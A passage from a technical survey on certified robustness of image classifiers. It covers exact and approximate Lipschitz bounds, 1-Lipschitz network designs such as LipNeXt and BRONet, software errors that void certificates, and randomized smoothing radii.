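They use Clarke's generalized gradient instead. At a kink, this is the set of all limits of gradients at smooth points approaching the kink, together with all weighted averages of those limits. They prove that the largest dual norm in these sets, over an open convex region such as the interior of a ball, is the exact local Lipschitz constant. They also prove that, for networks in general position, back-propagation produces exactly these sets if every slope between 0 and 1 is allowed at each kink. General position means that each additional unit required to be at its kink lowers the dimension of the set of qualifying inputs by one. Almost every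 choice of weights satisfies this condition, but the example violates it because both units switch at the same point of a one-dimensional input.

LipMIP then writes both the forward and the backward pass as a mixed-integer program, with a variable a for each undecided unit that is 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off. On the backward pass, the unit multiplies a derivative q by a. If q is known to lie between l and u, the product p = aq is the only number that satisfies

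la ≤ p ≤ ua and q − u(1 − a) ≤ p ≤ q − l(1 − a).

These inequalities are linear. Similar linear inequalities describe the forward pass, and also the dual norm when perturbations are measured in the 1-norm or infinity-norm. A standard solver maximises the dual norm subject to these constraints. Stopping the solver early still gives a valid upper bound. So does letting each a take any value between 0 and 1, which turns the problem into a linear program, LipLP, that is much faster to solve.

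The exact method can take exponential time, and hardness results suggest that this is unavoidable. Virmaux and Scaman proved that computing the global constant in the 2-norm is NP-hard. Jordan and Dimakis proved that even approximating the local constant is hard in the 1-norm and infinity-norm. Under the exponential time hypothesis, a standard assumption in complexity theory, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a result within a factor of D^(1−c) of the true constant for any c > 0, where D is the size of the network's description.

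Computing the distance to the decision boundary directly, without a Lipschitz constant, is also hard. Weng and colleagues proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate this distance in the 1-norm to within a factor slightly below ln n, where n is the number of units. Their proof starts from the set cover problem, which is to choose the fewest sets that together contain every element of a list. In the simplest version of the proof, each set becomes a pixel that is 0 or 1, and each element becomes a hidden unit that responds when any set containing it is switched on. The network's output changes only when every hidden unit responds, so the smallest perturbation of a blank image that changes the output switches on the fewest sets that cover the list.

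These theorems concern the worst possible networks, so they don't determine how loose a bound is on a particular trained network. LipMIP can measure that looseness if the network is small.

### Eight methods on the same networks

Jordan and Dimakis compared eight methods on small digit networks, which revealed CLEVER's errors. The table gives each computed constant as a multiple of the exact one, so a guaranteed bound must be at least 1. The last column is for networks with ten inputs trained on synthetic data, with the constants measured over the whole unit cube.

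| Method | Type of result | Digits | Time on digits | Synthetic data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest sampled gradient | lower bound | 0.58 | 0.33 s | 0.67 |
| CLEVER | estimate | 0.63 | 20.6 s | 1.28 |
| LipMIP | exact | 1 | 69.2 s | 1 |
| LipLP | upper bound | 1.39 | 0.23 s | 4.62 |
| Fast-Lip | upper bound | 1.63 | 0.002 s | 4.88 |
| LipSDP | upper bound | 2.14 | 20.6 s | 1.39 |
| SeqLip | estimate | 2.20 | 0.02 s | 1.99 |
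| Product of norms | upper bound | 3.13 | under 0.001 s | 10.97 |

On the digit networks, computing the sampled lower bound and LipLP's upper bound takes about half a second in total, and the upper bound is 2.4 times the lower bound. Dividing the margin by Fast-Lip's bound gives a radius 61% as large as dividing it by the exact constant would.

LipSDP is at a disadvantage on MNIST because it bounds the global constant in the 2-norm, while the test uses a small ball in the infinity-norm. On the synthetic data it gives the best upper bound by a wide margin. The region there is large, so Fast-Lip and LipLP probably leave many units undecided. Converting between norms also loosens the LipSDP bound by at most a factor of √10 with ten inputs, compared with √784 = 28 for MNIST.

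Jordan and Dimakis also tracked networks during training on synthetic data and found that the errors of the other methods grew. A method that looks accurate on random weights may therefore be much less accurate on a trained network. Surprisingly, penalising the squared size of the weights produced a larger exact Lipschitz constant than using no penalty. Training on one-step attacks reduced the constant the most.

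### Two sources of slack

A certificate can be too small because the computed bound exceeds L(R), or because L(R) itself is larger than the rate at which the margin can fall on the way to the boundary. Better algorithms for computing the bound can fix only the first problem.

The certificate applies L(R), the steepest slope in the ball, to the whole path to the boundary. This exaggerates how far the margin falls, and so understates the distance to the boundary, if the steepest gradient lies off the path, occurs on only part of it, or points in a direction that does not lower the margin. In the one-dimensional ReLU example at x = 0.5, the slope is steep only on the last part of the path, so the best local certificate is 0.5 although the boundary is 0.75 away.

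With two pixels, the error can be much larger. Let

g(x) = 1 − x₁ + 10 relu(x₂ − 0.1)

and let x be the origin, with perturbations measured in the 2-norm. The ReLU term can only raise the margin, so the boundary distance is 1. But once the ball's radius exceeds 0.1, it contains points with gradient (−1, 10), whose norm is 10.05. The best certificate from the exact local constant is therefore 0.1, a tenth of the true distance. Fast-Lip computes the constant exactly here, so this error comes entirely from the second source.

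Methods that bound the output directly can avoid much of this loss. Fast-Lin, which bounds the ReLU between two parallel lines, certifies a radius of 0.23. Bounding the ReLU below by zero instead shows that g is at least 1 − x₁, which certifies the full distance of 1.

In published results, the two sources usually appear together. For an MNIST network with two layers and 20 units per layer, Weng and colleagues used Reluplex, a complete but slow verifier, to find the exact infinity-norm distance. The average distance was 0.078, of which Fast-Lip certified 35% and Fast-Lin 40%. With three layers, the shares were 21% and 34%. These figures do not show how much of Fast-Lip's shortfall an exact Lipschitz constant would remove.

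Changes in a certificate are just as hard to interpret. Adversarial training raised Fast-Lip's average infinity-norm certificate for a four-layer MNIST network from 0.00145 to 0.0505, a factor of 35. Fast-Lin's rose from 0.0082 to 0.112, a factor of 14. Both methods bound the same true distances, so at least one certificate must have become tighter or looser instead of growing in proportion to robustness.

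### Faster semidefinite bounds and local versions

LipSDP puts the whole network into one matrix condition, and the computation needed to solve it rises steeply with depth. Xu and Sivaranjani's *ECLipsE* (2024) splits the condition into a sequence of small problems, one for each layer. Each problem produces a matrix that summarises the layers so far and is used in the next problem, so the total time grows linearly with depth. A faster variant replaces each small problem with a formula. Both versions are much faster than earlier semidefinite methods and give comparable bounds.

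These bounds are still global. Xu and Sivaranjani (2025), in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, add the information that Fast-Lip uses. At each layer, the algorithm computes every unit's pre-activation at the centre of a 2-norm ball and bounds its change by the ball's radius times a Lipschitz constant for that unit. The resulting range of pre-activations limits the slope of the activation function. For a ReLU unit, the slope is 1 if the unit is always on, 0 if it is always off, and between 0 and 1 if the range allows both. A tanh unit whose pre-activations stay far from zero has a narrow range of small slopes. The algorithm then solves the layer's semidefinite problem with these limits and moves to the next layer. If every unit in a layer has a fixed slope, the layer is affine, and the algorithm merges it with the following one.

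As the ball shrinks, more units have nearly fixed slopes, and the bound approaches the norm of the derivative at the centre. Xu and Sivaranjani prove that the bound is valid for every ball. They report significantly tighter bounds than global methods give, and speedups of several orders of magnitude over traditional semidefinite methods. They recommend trying the closed-form variant first and moving to a slower one if the bound is too loose.

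Xu and Sivaranjani test speed and scaling on randomly generated networks with five inputs and two outputs, some with 25 layers. These networks test how the method scales with depth, but image classifiers have hundreds or thousands of inputs. Jordan and Dimakis found that errors grow during training, so results on random networks may not hold for trained ones. Xu and Sivaranjani also compare two networks trained on MNIST, one ordinarily and one for robustness, and find that the local bounds closely track robustness.

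These experiments compare the method only with other Lipschitz estimators, such as LipSDP and SeqLip, not with verifiers that bound the output directly. In the 2018 comparison, direct bounds gave larger average certificates than Fast-Lip for every network in both the 2-norm and the infinity-norm. The local semidefinite method should be less affected than Fast-Lip by incompatible gradient entries, but it cannot remove the slack that remains even when L(R) is exact.

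The case for direct verification is even stronger with exact methods. LipMIP encodes both the forward and the backward pass, while a mixed-integer verifier encodes only the forward pass and computes the distance to the decision boundary directly. A Lipschitz bound is more useful when the same bound can be reused for many inputs. With a global constant, certifying each new image takes only one run of the network, whereas a direct verifier has to start again for every image.

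## Networks built to have Lipschitz constant one

The computable bounds on an ordinary network's global Lipschitz constant are too loose to certify much. The alternative is to train a network whose layers are constrained so that the product of their norms is one and is a nearly tight bound on the Lipschitz constant. The output of such a 1-Lipschitz network never changes by more than its input does. All norms here are 2-norms unless stated otherwise.

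*Lipschitz Thinking*, an October 2026 tutorial by Brau, Piras and colleagues, compares an ordinary ResNet-56 with a 1-Lipschitz network on one CIFAR-10 image. The ResNet has a margin of 10.2, but a step of about 0.07 against the margin's gradient reduces it to zero. The 1-Lipschitz network has a margin of only about 0.34, but its certified radius is about 0.24, more than three times the distance at which the ResNet fails.

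### From scores to a certificate

Suppose that the whole vector of scores f has Lipschitz constant L, so that ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖ ≤ L‖δ‖. The margin of class c over class j is the dot product of f with a vector that has 1 in position c, −1 in position j and zeros elsewhere. This vector has length √2, so the margin falls by at most √2 L‖δ‖. With g(x) as the smallest margin over any rival, the certificate is

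g(x) / (√2 L).

In the worst case, the predicted class's score falls by L‖δ‖/√2 and the rival's rises by the same amount, so the gap between them shrinks by √2 L‖δ‖. If we measure both inputs and scores in the p-norm, the factor √2 becomes 2^(1/q), where 1/p + 1/q = 1. It is 2 for the infinity-norm, where both scores can move by the full L‖δ‖, and 1 for the 1-norm.

The certificate allows for every change in the scores of length up to L‖δ‖. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (Massena, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) points out that some of these changes may not be attainable from any input in the ball. Bounding each margin separately removes part of this slack. Suppose that everything before the last layer is 1-Lipschitz, and that the last layer's weight vectors for two classes have length one and meet at 60 degrees. Their difference has length 1, so the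 margin is 1-Lipschitz and the certified radius equals the margin. The last layer's norm is √1.5, so the general formula divides the margin by √3, which gives a radius 42% smaller. If the weight vectors are orthogonal, both methods give the same radius.

Either way, computing the certificate adds almost no time to the forward pass. Massena and colleagues need less than 0.1 seconds per image to certify networks that label every pixel of a 1,024 by 1,024 street scene.

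### Keeping the gradient norm at one

Dividing all scores by a large enough number makes an ordinary network 1-Lipschitz, but this rescaling does not change the certificate. Making the bound tight is difficult and requires gradients whose norm stays close to one.

A square matrix W is orthogonal if WᵀW is the identity, which implies ‖Wx‖ = ‖x‖ for every x. Back-propagation multiplies the gradient by Wᵀ, which also preserves its length. If the activation functions preserve the gradient's length as well, each score's gradient has the same norm at every input, regardless of the number of layers. The product of the layer norms then equals the score's Lipschitz constant.

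A layer with different numbers of inputs and outputs has a rectangular weight matrix. Luo and colleagues prove that such a matrix has Lipschitz constant one if its rows or its columns are orthonormal. A layer with orthonormal rows has at most as many outputs as inputs. It may discard some directions of the input, but it preserves the norm of every gradient that passes back through it. A layer with more outputs than inputs can have orthonormal columns, which preserve distances between inputs but can shorten gradients.

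ReLU units shorten gradients in every layer, because back-propagation zeroes the entries of inactive units. If half the units are inactive and the gradient is spread evenly over all of them, its norm falls by a factor of √2 per layer. After ten layers the gradient norm is 1/32, while the product of layer norms is still one, so the certificate is 32 times smaller than the first-order radius.

Constraining the norm of each layer reduces a ReLU network's expressive power, as the absolute value shows. A ReLU network can write |t| as relu(t) + relu(−t), with weights (1, −1) in the first layer and (1, 1) in the second. Each has norm √2, and scaling both to norm one gives |t|/2, which has only half the permitted slope. Brau and colleagues' tutorial cites a proof by Anil and colleagues that no stack of norm-constrained ReLU layers can represent |t| while preserving the gradient norm.

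1-Lipschitz networks therefore use other activations. The absolute value multiplies each gradient entry by 1 or −1. MinMax groups the units into pairs and returns the larger value of each pair followed by the smaller, and GroupSort sorts larger groups. Sorting only rearranges the gradient entries, so the gradient keeps its length. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) prove in *LipNeXt* that MinMax is the absolute value in rotated coordinates. For example, rotating the pair (1, 3) by 45 degrees gives (−2, 4)/√2, taking the absolute value of the first entry gives (2, 4)/√2, and reversing the rotation gives (3, 1).

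Residual layers can keep ReLU and still produce the absolute value. The convex potential layer subtracts a scaled correction from its input:

x − (2/‖θ‖²) θᵀ relu(θx + b).

With a single input, θ = 1 and b = 0, the layer computes x − 2 relu(x), which equals −|x|. In general, the layer's matrix of derivatives is I − (2/‖θ‖²) θᵀDθ, where D records which units are on. The eigenvalues of θᵀDθ lie between 0 and ‖θ‖², so the eigenvalues of the full matrix lie between −1 and 1, and the layer is 1-Lipschitz for any weights. With one hidden unit, the layer is the identity when the unit is off and a reflection when it is on, so it never shortens a gradient.

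Anil and colleagues proved that GroupSort networks can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function on a closed, bounded set, and Murari and colleagues (2025) proved the same for 1-Lipschitz residual networks with ReLU. Both results cover functions with a single output. The GroupSort proof assumes weights constrained in the infinity-norm and doesn't carry over directly to the 2-norm.

### LipNeXt, step by step

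An ordinary gradient step makes an orthogonal weight matrix W slightly non-orthogonal. A penalty on ‖WᵀW − I‖² keeps W only approximately orthogonal. Many networks instead compute W throughout training from an unconstrained matrix, using a formula that always returns an orthogonal matrix. Convolutions are harder because an orthogonal filter matrix does not make the convolution orthogonal. Several methods therefore take the Fourier transform of the image and apply an orthogonal matrix at each frequency.

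LipNeXt, published in January 2026, avoids both the formula and the convolution. Each block takes a grid of positions, with a vector of channels at each position, and processes it in five steps.

1. Add a learned number to all channels at each position, so that later steps can distinguish positions.
2. Multiply the channel vector at every position by an orthogonal matrix R.
3. Move a sixteenth of the channels one position to the left, and equal shares to the right, up and down. Values that leave the grid re-enter on the opposite side.
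4. Multiply by Rᵀ and then by a second orthogonal matrix M, and add a constant to each channel.
5. Take the absolute value of three quarters of the channels.

The first four steps preserve the distance between any two inputs, and the last preserves the gradient norm. After the final block, the network takes the 2-norm of each channel over all positions. By the triangle inequality, this norm changes by no more than the channel does.

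The shift in step 3 replaces a convolution within each channel. Hu and colleagues prove that a convolution of one channel that wraps around at the edges preserves distances only if its kernel has a single non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution only shifts the channel and perhaps changes its sign. The theorem holds for kernels up to half the image's width, but it can fail for larger ones. On a row of three pixels, for example, the kernel (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3) also preserves distances. To preserve distances, a kernel must have a zero dot product with every shifted copy of itself. If a kernel within the size limit had more than one non-zero entry, some shift would make only its outermost non-zero entries overlap, and the dot product would be their product, which is not zero.

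To keep R and M orthogonal, the optimiser turns each gradient step into a rotation. It multiplies the current matrix by

exp(Δ) = I + Δ + Δ²/2 + Δ³/6 + ⋯,

where Δᵀ = −Δ, which makes exp(Δ) orthogonal. Large networks train with small steps, so two to four terms after I usually suffice. For a rotation by an angle t, stopping at Δ²/2 lengthens vectors by a fraction of about t⁴/8. This is tiny for one step, but it accumulates over many thousands. Once per epoch, the optimiser therefore replaces each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one. It also goes back every few steps and applies only half of the accumulated rotation, which stabilises training.

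On CIFAR-10, a LipNeXt network with 256 million parameters classifies 85.0% of test images correctly and certifies 73.2% at radius 36/255, or about 0.14. A certified percentage counts only images that the network classifies correctly. Without the shifts, these figures fall to 62.2% and 53.6%, because information cannot move between positions. Shifting every channel gives 79.0% and 67.4%, and Hu and colleagues suspect that the network then loses information about where features were. Omitting the once-per-epoch correction lowers the figures by only 0.2 and 0.9 points.

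### Losses that enlarge the margin

Even with a tight Lipschitz constant, a network has small certified radii if its margins are small. One common loss subtracts an offset m from the correct class's score before computing the cross-entropy. With m = √2 Lε, the correct class still has the highest score after the subtraction only if its original lead exceeds the margin needed for radius ε. A temperature, which divides all scores, controls how sharply the loss distinguishes margins above and below that level. GloRo, a training method from 2021, adds an artificial class whose score is the runner-up's plus √2 Lε. The network certifies an image at radius ε exactly when this class does not have the highest score. LipNeXt uses EMMA, a later variant that sets a separate offset for each rival class, and trains for radii up to 1.5 times the test radius.

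A network may be unable to give every image a large margin. If two images a distance D apart have different predicted classes, their certified balls cannot overlap, so the two radii add up to at most D. A small Lipschitz constant also limits the network's capacity, meaning its ability to fit arbitrary labels. In *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025) prove a lower bound on the average margin loss that rises as this capacity falls.

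They therefore oppose an earlier loss that rewards every increase in any margin. Their logit annealing loss is

−T(1 − p)^β log p,

where p is the probability of the correct class after the offset and the temperature T. Once an image has a comfortable margin, p is near one and the factor (1 − p)^β removes most of the incentive to enlarge the margin further. On CIFAR-100, the median certified radius was 0.258 with cross-entropy, 0.275 with the reward for larger margins and 0.284 with logit annealing. The gain does not extend to every radius. For a medium-sized CIFAR-10 network, the new loss raised certified accuracy at 36/255 from 68.9% to 69.7% but lowered it at 108/255 from 42.7% to 40.7%.

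### LipNeXt and BRONet compared

Lai and colleagues' network, BRONet, computes each orthogonal matrix from an unconstrained matrix V with fewer columns than rows:

W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ.

The matrix V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ projects a vector onto the space spanned by V's columns. W reverses that component and leaves the rest unchanged, so it is a reflection. For V = (1, 1)ᵀ, it maps (a, b) to (−b, −a). The formula gives an orthogonal matrix in exact arithmetic, without an iterative approximation. For convolutions, BRONet applies the formula at each frequency.

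The table shows percentages of CIFAR-10 test images for networks trained without extra data. AOL is an earlier network with almost orthogonal layers, and LiResNet is the residual network that both newer designs are based on.

| Network | Parameters | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL | 136M | 71.6 | 64.0 | 56.4 | 49.0 |
| LiResNet | 83M | 81.0 | 69.8 | 56.3 | 42.9 |
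| BRONet | 68M | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| LipNeXt | 64M | 81.5 | 71.2 | 59.2 | 45.9 |
| LipNeXt | 256M | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |

At similar size and clean accuracy, LipNeXt's certified accuracy is 0.6 to 3.4 points higher than BRONet's. The two also use different training losses, so the architecture may not explain the whole gap. The larger LipNeXt has higher clean accuracy than the smaller one but certifies fewer images at the two larger radii. AOL still certifies the most images at radius 108/255, but its clean accuracy is about 10 to 13 points lower than BRONet's and LipNeXt's.

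On ImageNet, Hu and colleagues trained separate networks for the two radii, so no single network achieves both halves of a row.

| Network | Parameters | Clean, trained for 36/255 | Certified at 36/255 | Clean, trained for 1 | Certified at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51M | 45.6 | 35.0 | 18.8 | 14.2 |
| BRONet | 86M | 49.3 | 37.6 | – | – |
| BRONet, with generated images | 86M | 52.3 | 40.7 | – | – |
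| LipNeXt | 1B | 55.9 | 40.3 | 40.2 | 21.1 |
| LipNeXt | 2B | 57.0 | 41.2 | 41.0 | 22.4 |

At radius 36/255, the largest LipNeXt has a certified accuracy only half a percentage point higher than a BRONet with one twenty-third as many parameters, which was trained with two million generated images. LipNeXt has a clearer advantage in training speed. On the same type of hardware, an epoch took 8.9 minutes for the one-billion-parameter LipNeXt and 10.5 minutes for BRONet, whose Fourier transforms require higher-precision complex numbers.

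In scaling tests on 400 ImageNet classes, quadrupling the width raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. Doubling the depth from 64 to 128 blocks changed it from 26.9% to 26.8%.

Other experiments suggest that data matters more than the choice of layer. Lai and colleagues compared seven types of convolutional layer in nearly the same CIFAR-10 network, trained with generated images, and certified between 76.4% and 78.3% at 36/255. In *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness*, Hu, Leino and colleagues (2023) varied the data for another network, which certified 69.2% without generated images and 78.1% with three for each real image. They believe that generated images help because they are easier to classify, so the network uses less of its limited capacity on unusual examples. The gain relies on outside information, because the classifier that filtered out poor images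 had been pretrained on 940 million photographs.

### How tight the certificates are

A network's true robust accuracy lies between its certified accuracy and its accuracy under attack. Hu and colleagues (2023) report both for networks that combine regularised convolutions with orthogonal dense layers. In each cell, the first percentage is certified accuracy and the second is accuracy under AutoAttack.

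| Data | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 87.0 | 78.1 to 82.3 | 66.6 to 76.4 | 53.5 to 69.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 62.1 | 50.1 to 55.5 | 38.5 to 48.7 | 29.0 to 42.2 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 48.4 | 37.0 to 42.9 | 26.8 to 38.1 | 18.6 to 33.7 |

For CIFAR-10, the gap between accuracy under attack and certified accuracy is 4.2 points at the smallest radius and 16.1 at the largest. This is far narrower than for the adversarially trained MNIST network whose error under attack was between 3% and 100%. A stronger attack or a better certificate could narrow the gap further, but the figures do not show whether the attack or the certificate accounts for more of it. The LipNeXt paper does not report accuracy under attack, so we cannot tell how much of the network's robustness the certificates miss.

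### Scores that equal the distance

The ideal score for a two-class problem is the signed distance to the decision boundary, which is positive on one side and negative on the other. The score 1 − |x| for the circular boundary was an example. With a signed-distance score, the certificate equals the distance to the boundary, with no factor of √2 because there is only one score.

*The Price of Robustness* (2026) proves that such a score is 1-Lipschitz for any two-class classifier on a bounded, connected domain. Straight lines between inputs must also stay in the domain, as they do for images with pixel limits. If two inputs lie on the same side, either one can reach the boundary by way of the other, so their distances to the boundary differ by at most the distance between them. If they lie on opposite sides, the straight line between them crosses the boundary. Each input is at least as close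 to the boundary as it is to the crossing point, so their distances to the boundary add up to at most the length of the line.

Every two-class classifier, however fragile, has a 1-Lipschitz score with the same decision boundary and exact certificates. The Lipschitz constraint therefore rules out no decision boundary when there are two classes, though it may still be hard to find a network that represents such a score.

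Conversely, a 1-Lipschitz score that is zero on the boundary never exceeds the distance to it, but can be smaller wherever the gradient's norm is below one. In 2023, Brau, Rossolini, Biondi and Buttazzo proposed unitary-gradient networks, designed so that the gradient has norm one. If the score is also smooth in a region around the boundary, it equals the signed distance near the boundary, and the certificate equals the size of the smallest adversarial perturbation.

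Without the smoothness condition, a unit gradient doesn't guarantee an exact certificate. Suppose a margin of 1 falls to 0.5 at distance 0.5, rises back to 1 at distance 1 and falls to zero at distance 2, while in the other direction it only rises. The slope is 1 or −1 except at the kinks, but the certificate is 1 and the boundary distance is 2. Layers with absolute values or sorting create such kinks. With several classes, every margin would need to be smooth and have a unit gradient. Even an exact certificate can be tiny if the boundary passes close to the image.

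Training can also push a score towards the signed distance. *Robust One-Class Classification with Signed Distance Function using 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2023) does this for data with only one class. It creates a second class that fills the rest of the input space, apart from a small gap, and trains a 1-Lipschitz network to separate the two. The loss combines a hinge term with a term that rewards a larger difference between the two classes' average scores, which favours scores as steep as the constraint allows. The paper proves that the optimum of this loss is the signed distance, but training may not reach it.

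### When the software breaks the guarantee

The theorem behind the certificate assumes a valid upper bound on L and exact arithmetic. Because power iteration approaches a layer's norm from below, stopping it early makes the certified radius too large. Gram iteration squares the matrix repeatedly instead of multiplying a vector by it, and approaches the norm from above.

A diagonal matrix with entries 1 and 0.9 has norm 1. Four steps of power iteration from the vector (1, 1) estimate this norm as 0.985, while four steps of Gram iteration estimate it as 1.001. If each of 20 layers has the 1.5% error from power iteration, the certified radius is 35% too large. With Gram iteration, the radius is about 2% too small, so the certificate still holds.

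Tobler and colleagues wrote a certifier in Dafny, a language for writing programs with computer-checked proofs, and found exploitable errors in GloRo's reference implementation. According to Brau and colleagues' tutorial, that implementation certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at radius 1.58 in one demonstration, but attacks found adversarial examples within that radius for more images than it had left uncertified.

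Other implementations have also failed. Hu and colleagues reported in 2023 that the public code for SLL produced layers that were not 1-Lipschitz, and used a corrected version for their own SLL results. Lai and colleagues note that SOC, which computes orthogonal convolutions with a truncated series, may exceed a Lipschitz constant of one. They also found that LOT, which relies on Newton's method, can lose orthogonality even with 64-bit numbers.

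LipNeXt trains in bfloat16, a format that keeps only two to three significant digits. This saves time, but whether the Lipschitz constant of one holds then depends on the precision of the whole computation. A careful certifier would compute an upper bound on the norm of each stored matrix, allow for rounding in the forward pass, and divide the margin by the resulting constant instead of assuming a constant of one.

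### The cost in accuracy

In the comparison by Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues, an ordinary Swin Transformer classified 84.19% of ImageNet images correctly. The best LipNeXt networks reach 57.0% when trained for radius 36/255 and 41.0% when trained for radius 1. Even radius 1 is a weak guarantee by some standards, because a change of that size spread evenly over the 150,528 values of an ImageNet photograph alters each by only 0.66/255.

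The loss of accuracy is much smaller on CIFAR-10 if enough data is available. With generated images, a LipNeXt with 512 million parameters reaches 92.7% clean accuracy and 81.7% certified accuracy at radius 36/255. Doubling the model from 256 million parameters added 4.5 points of clean accuracy but only 0.9 points of certified accuracy at radius 108/255. More data also has diminishing returns, since each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set adds about 5% of certified accuracy, according to a finding by Prach and Lampert cited in Brau and colleagues' tutorial.

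The Lipschitz constraint also excludes standard attention, the operation with which transformers combine information from different parts of an input. Attention replaces each token, a vector that represents one part, with a weighted average of all tokens, and the weights depend on products between tokens. Take three tokens with one value each, t, s and −s, and let all learned weights be 1. At t = 0, the derivative of the first output with respect to t is

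(1 + 2s²)/3.

This is 1 for s = 1 and 67 for s = 10, so no constant bounds it for all inputs. If the inputs are bounded, a finite constant exists, but it can be very large.

Researchers have replaced the dot products in self-attention with squared distances or cosine similarities, which allow a Lipschitz bound. With squared distances, the bound grows with the number of tokens. Hu and colleagues (2023) tried a simpler substitute, a learned linear mixture of all positions, and gained at most 0.3 points of certified accuracy on CIFAR-10. According to Brau and colleagues, no transformer has yet been certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

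## Randomized smoothing as a Lipschitz certificate

Randomized smoothing gives a Lipschitz certificate for any classifier, without constraints on its layers. It adds fresh random noise to many copies of the input, classifies each copy, and returns the most common answer. Averaging over the noise limits how fast each class's share of the votes can change as the input moves, and this limit is the same for every network. Norms here are 2-norms unless stated otherwise.

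### Why the vote share has a bounded slope

The base classifier is the original network. The noise ε adds an independent normal random number with mean zero and standard deviation σ to each pixel. Let p(x) be the probability that the base classifier returns class c for x + ε. The smoothed classifier predicts the class with the highest such probability.

Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) prove two bounds on the slope of p in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*. The first is a plain Lipschitz constant, √(2/π)/σ. Half of this constant is also a valid bound, because each vote counts as 0 or 1. With σ = 0.5 and p(x) = 0.99, the probability has to fall by 0.49 to reach one half, so the smaller constant certifies a radius of 0.61. This radius is pessimistic, since p can be that steep only where it is close to one half.

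The second bound accounts for the flattening near 0 and 1. Let Φ(a) be the probability that a standard normal variable is below a, and let φ be its density. Then Φ⁻¹(p(x)) has Lipschitz constant 1/σ for any base classifier.

To prove this, let f be 1 where the base classifier returns c and 0 elsewhere. Differentiating the density of the noise gives

∇p(x) = E[ε f(x + ε)] / σ².

In the direction of a unit vector u, the slope of p is therefore E[Z f(x + ε)]/σ, where Z = u·ε/σ is a standard normal variable. Among all base classifiers with the same p(x), this slope is largest for the one that returns c exactly where Z is largest. Any other choice leaves out some points with a high Z in favour of points with a lower Z, and exchanging them raises the average. The best set is the half-space Z ≥ −Φ⁻¹(p), for which the expectation equals φ(Φ⁻¹(p)). Hence

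‖∇p(x)‖ ≤ φ(Φ⁻¹(p(x))) / σ.

By the chain rule, the gradient of Φ⁻¹(p(x)) is ∇p(x) divided by φ(Φ⁻¹(p(x))), so its norm is at most 1/σ.

### The certified radius

Let p_A be the probability of the predicted class and p_B that of the runner-up. The difference Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) serves as the margin. A perturbation δ changes each term by at most ‖δ‖/σ, so the prediction stays the same within the radius

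(σ/2) (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter had already proved this formula in 2019 with the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result from hypothesis testing.

If σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and a single rival class has the remaining 0.01, the certified radius is 1.16, since Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.326 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.326. This is nearly twice the 0.61 from the plain Lipschitz constant. If ten rivals shared the 0.01 equally, the radius would be 1.35. Levine, Kumar and colleagues note in *Tight Second-Order Certificates for Randomized Smoothing* (2020) that the leading implementations estimate only p_A and treat all other classes as one rival. The radius is then σΦ⁻¹(p_A), and a certificate exists only if p_A is above one half.

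The score σΦ⁻¹(p(x)) is 1-Lipschitz and equals zero where p is one half, so its value at x is the certified radius. The proof holds even if the base classifier has jumps, very large gradients or masked gradients. The guarantee covers only the smoothed classifier, and the base classifier's decision boundary may be much closer to x.

### Exact for linear base classifiers

Suppose that the base classifier returns c where w·x + b is positive, and that x lies at distance r from the boundary. Only the noise component perpendicular to the boundary matters, and this is normal with standard deviation σ. The noisy copy stays on the correct side with probability p(x) = Φ(r/σ), so

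σΦ⁻¹(p(x)) = r

for every σ. Smoothing leaves the boundary of a linear classifier where it was, so the certificate equals the linear formula, (w·x + b)/‖w‖.

A half-space is also the extreme case in the proof above. No formula can certify a larger radius from p_A alone, because the base classifier might be linear. For any other base classifier, the certified radius is smaller than the distance to the smoothed classifier's boundary.

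An example with one pixel t shows how far the certified radius can fall below the actual distance to a change in prediction. Let the noise have standard deviation σ = 1, and let the base classifier return c for t between −1 and 1 and one other class elsewhere. At t = 0, the probability p that the base classifier returns c under noise is 0.683, which gives a certified radius of 0.475, but the smoothed classifier changes its prediction only at a distance of 0.933. The actual distance is larger because half of the errors lie on each side, so a step to the right moves toward one half and away from the other.

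With many pixels, the loss can be far larger. Suppose the base classifier returns c inside a ball around an ImageNet photograph, and p is 0.99 at the centre. The squared length of the noise has mean dσ² and standard deviation about σ²√(2d), where d is 150,528. A step δ adds ‖δ‖² to the mean squared distance from the centre. p falls to one half when ‖δ‖² reaches 2.33 standard deviations, which happens when ‖δ‖ is about 35.7σ. For σ = 0.5, the boundary is 17.9 away, but the certified radius is only 1.16.

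### What the gradient adds

The gradient of p has its largest norm when the base classifier is linear. A smaller gradient rules out that worst case and allows a larger certificate. Levine and colleagues derived such a certificate, as did Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2020) in *Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing*, and the two are identical for the 2-norm. Levine and colleagues took the idea from Singla and Feizi, who needed a bound on the network's Hessian. Smoothing itself limits the curvature of p, so the certificate for a smoothed classifier doesn't need that bound.

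Let G be the norm of ∇p(x). The worst base classifier with a given p and G returns c in a slab between two parallel planes, both perpendicular to the gradient. In units of σ, and measured from x towards the nearer plane, let the planes lie at u and v, with u < v. They satisfy

Φ(v) − Φ(u) = p and φ(v) − φ(u) = σG.

A step of length ρ towards the nearer plane lowers the probability to Φ(v − ρ/σ) − Φ(u − ρ/σ), and the certified radius is the ρ at which this equals one half. When G is at its maximum, the far plane is at infinity and the radius equals Cohen's. When G is zero, the slab is symmetric around x and the gain is largest. Solving the equations gives the following radii.

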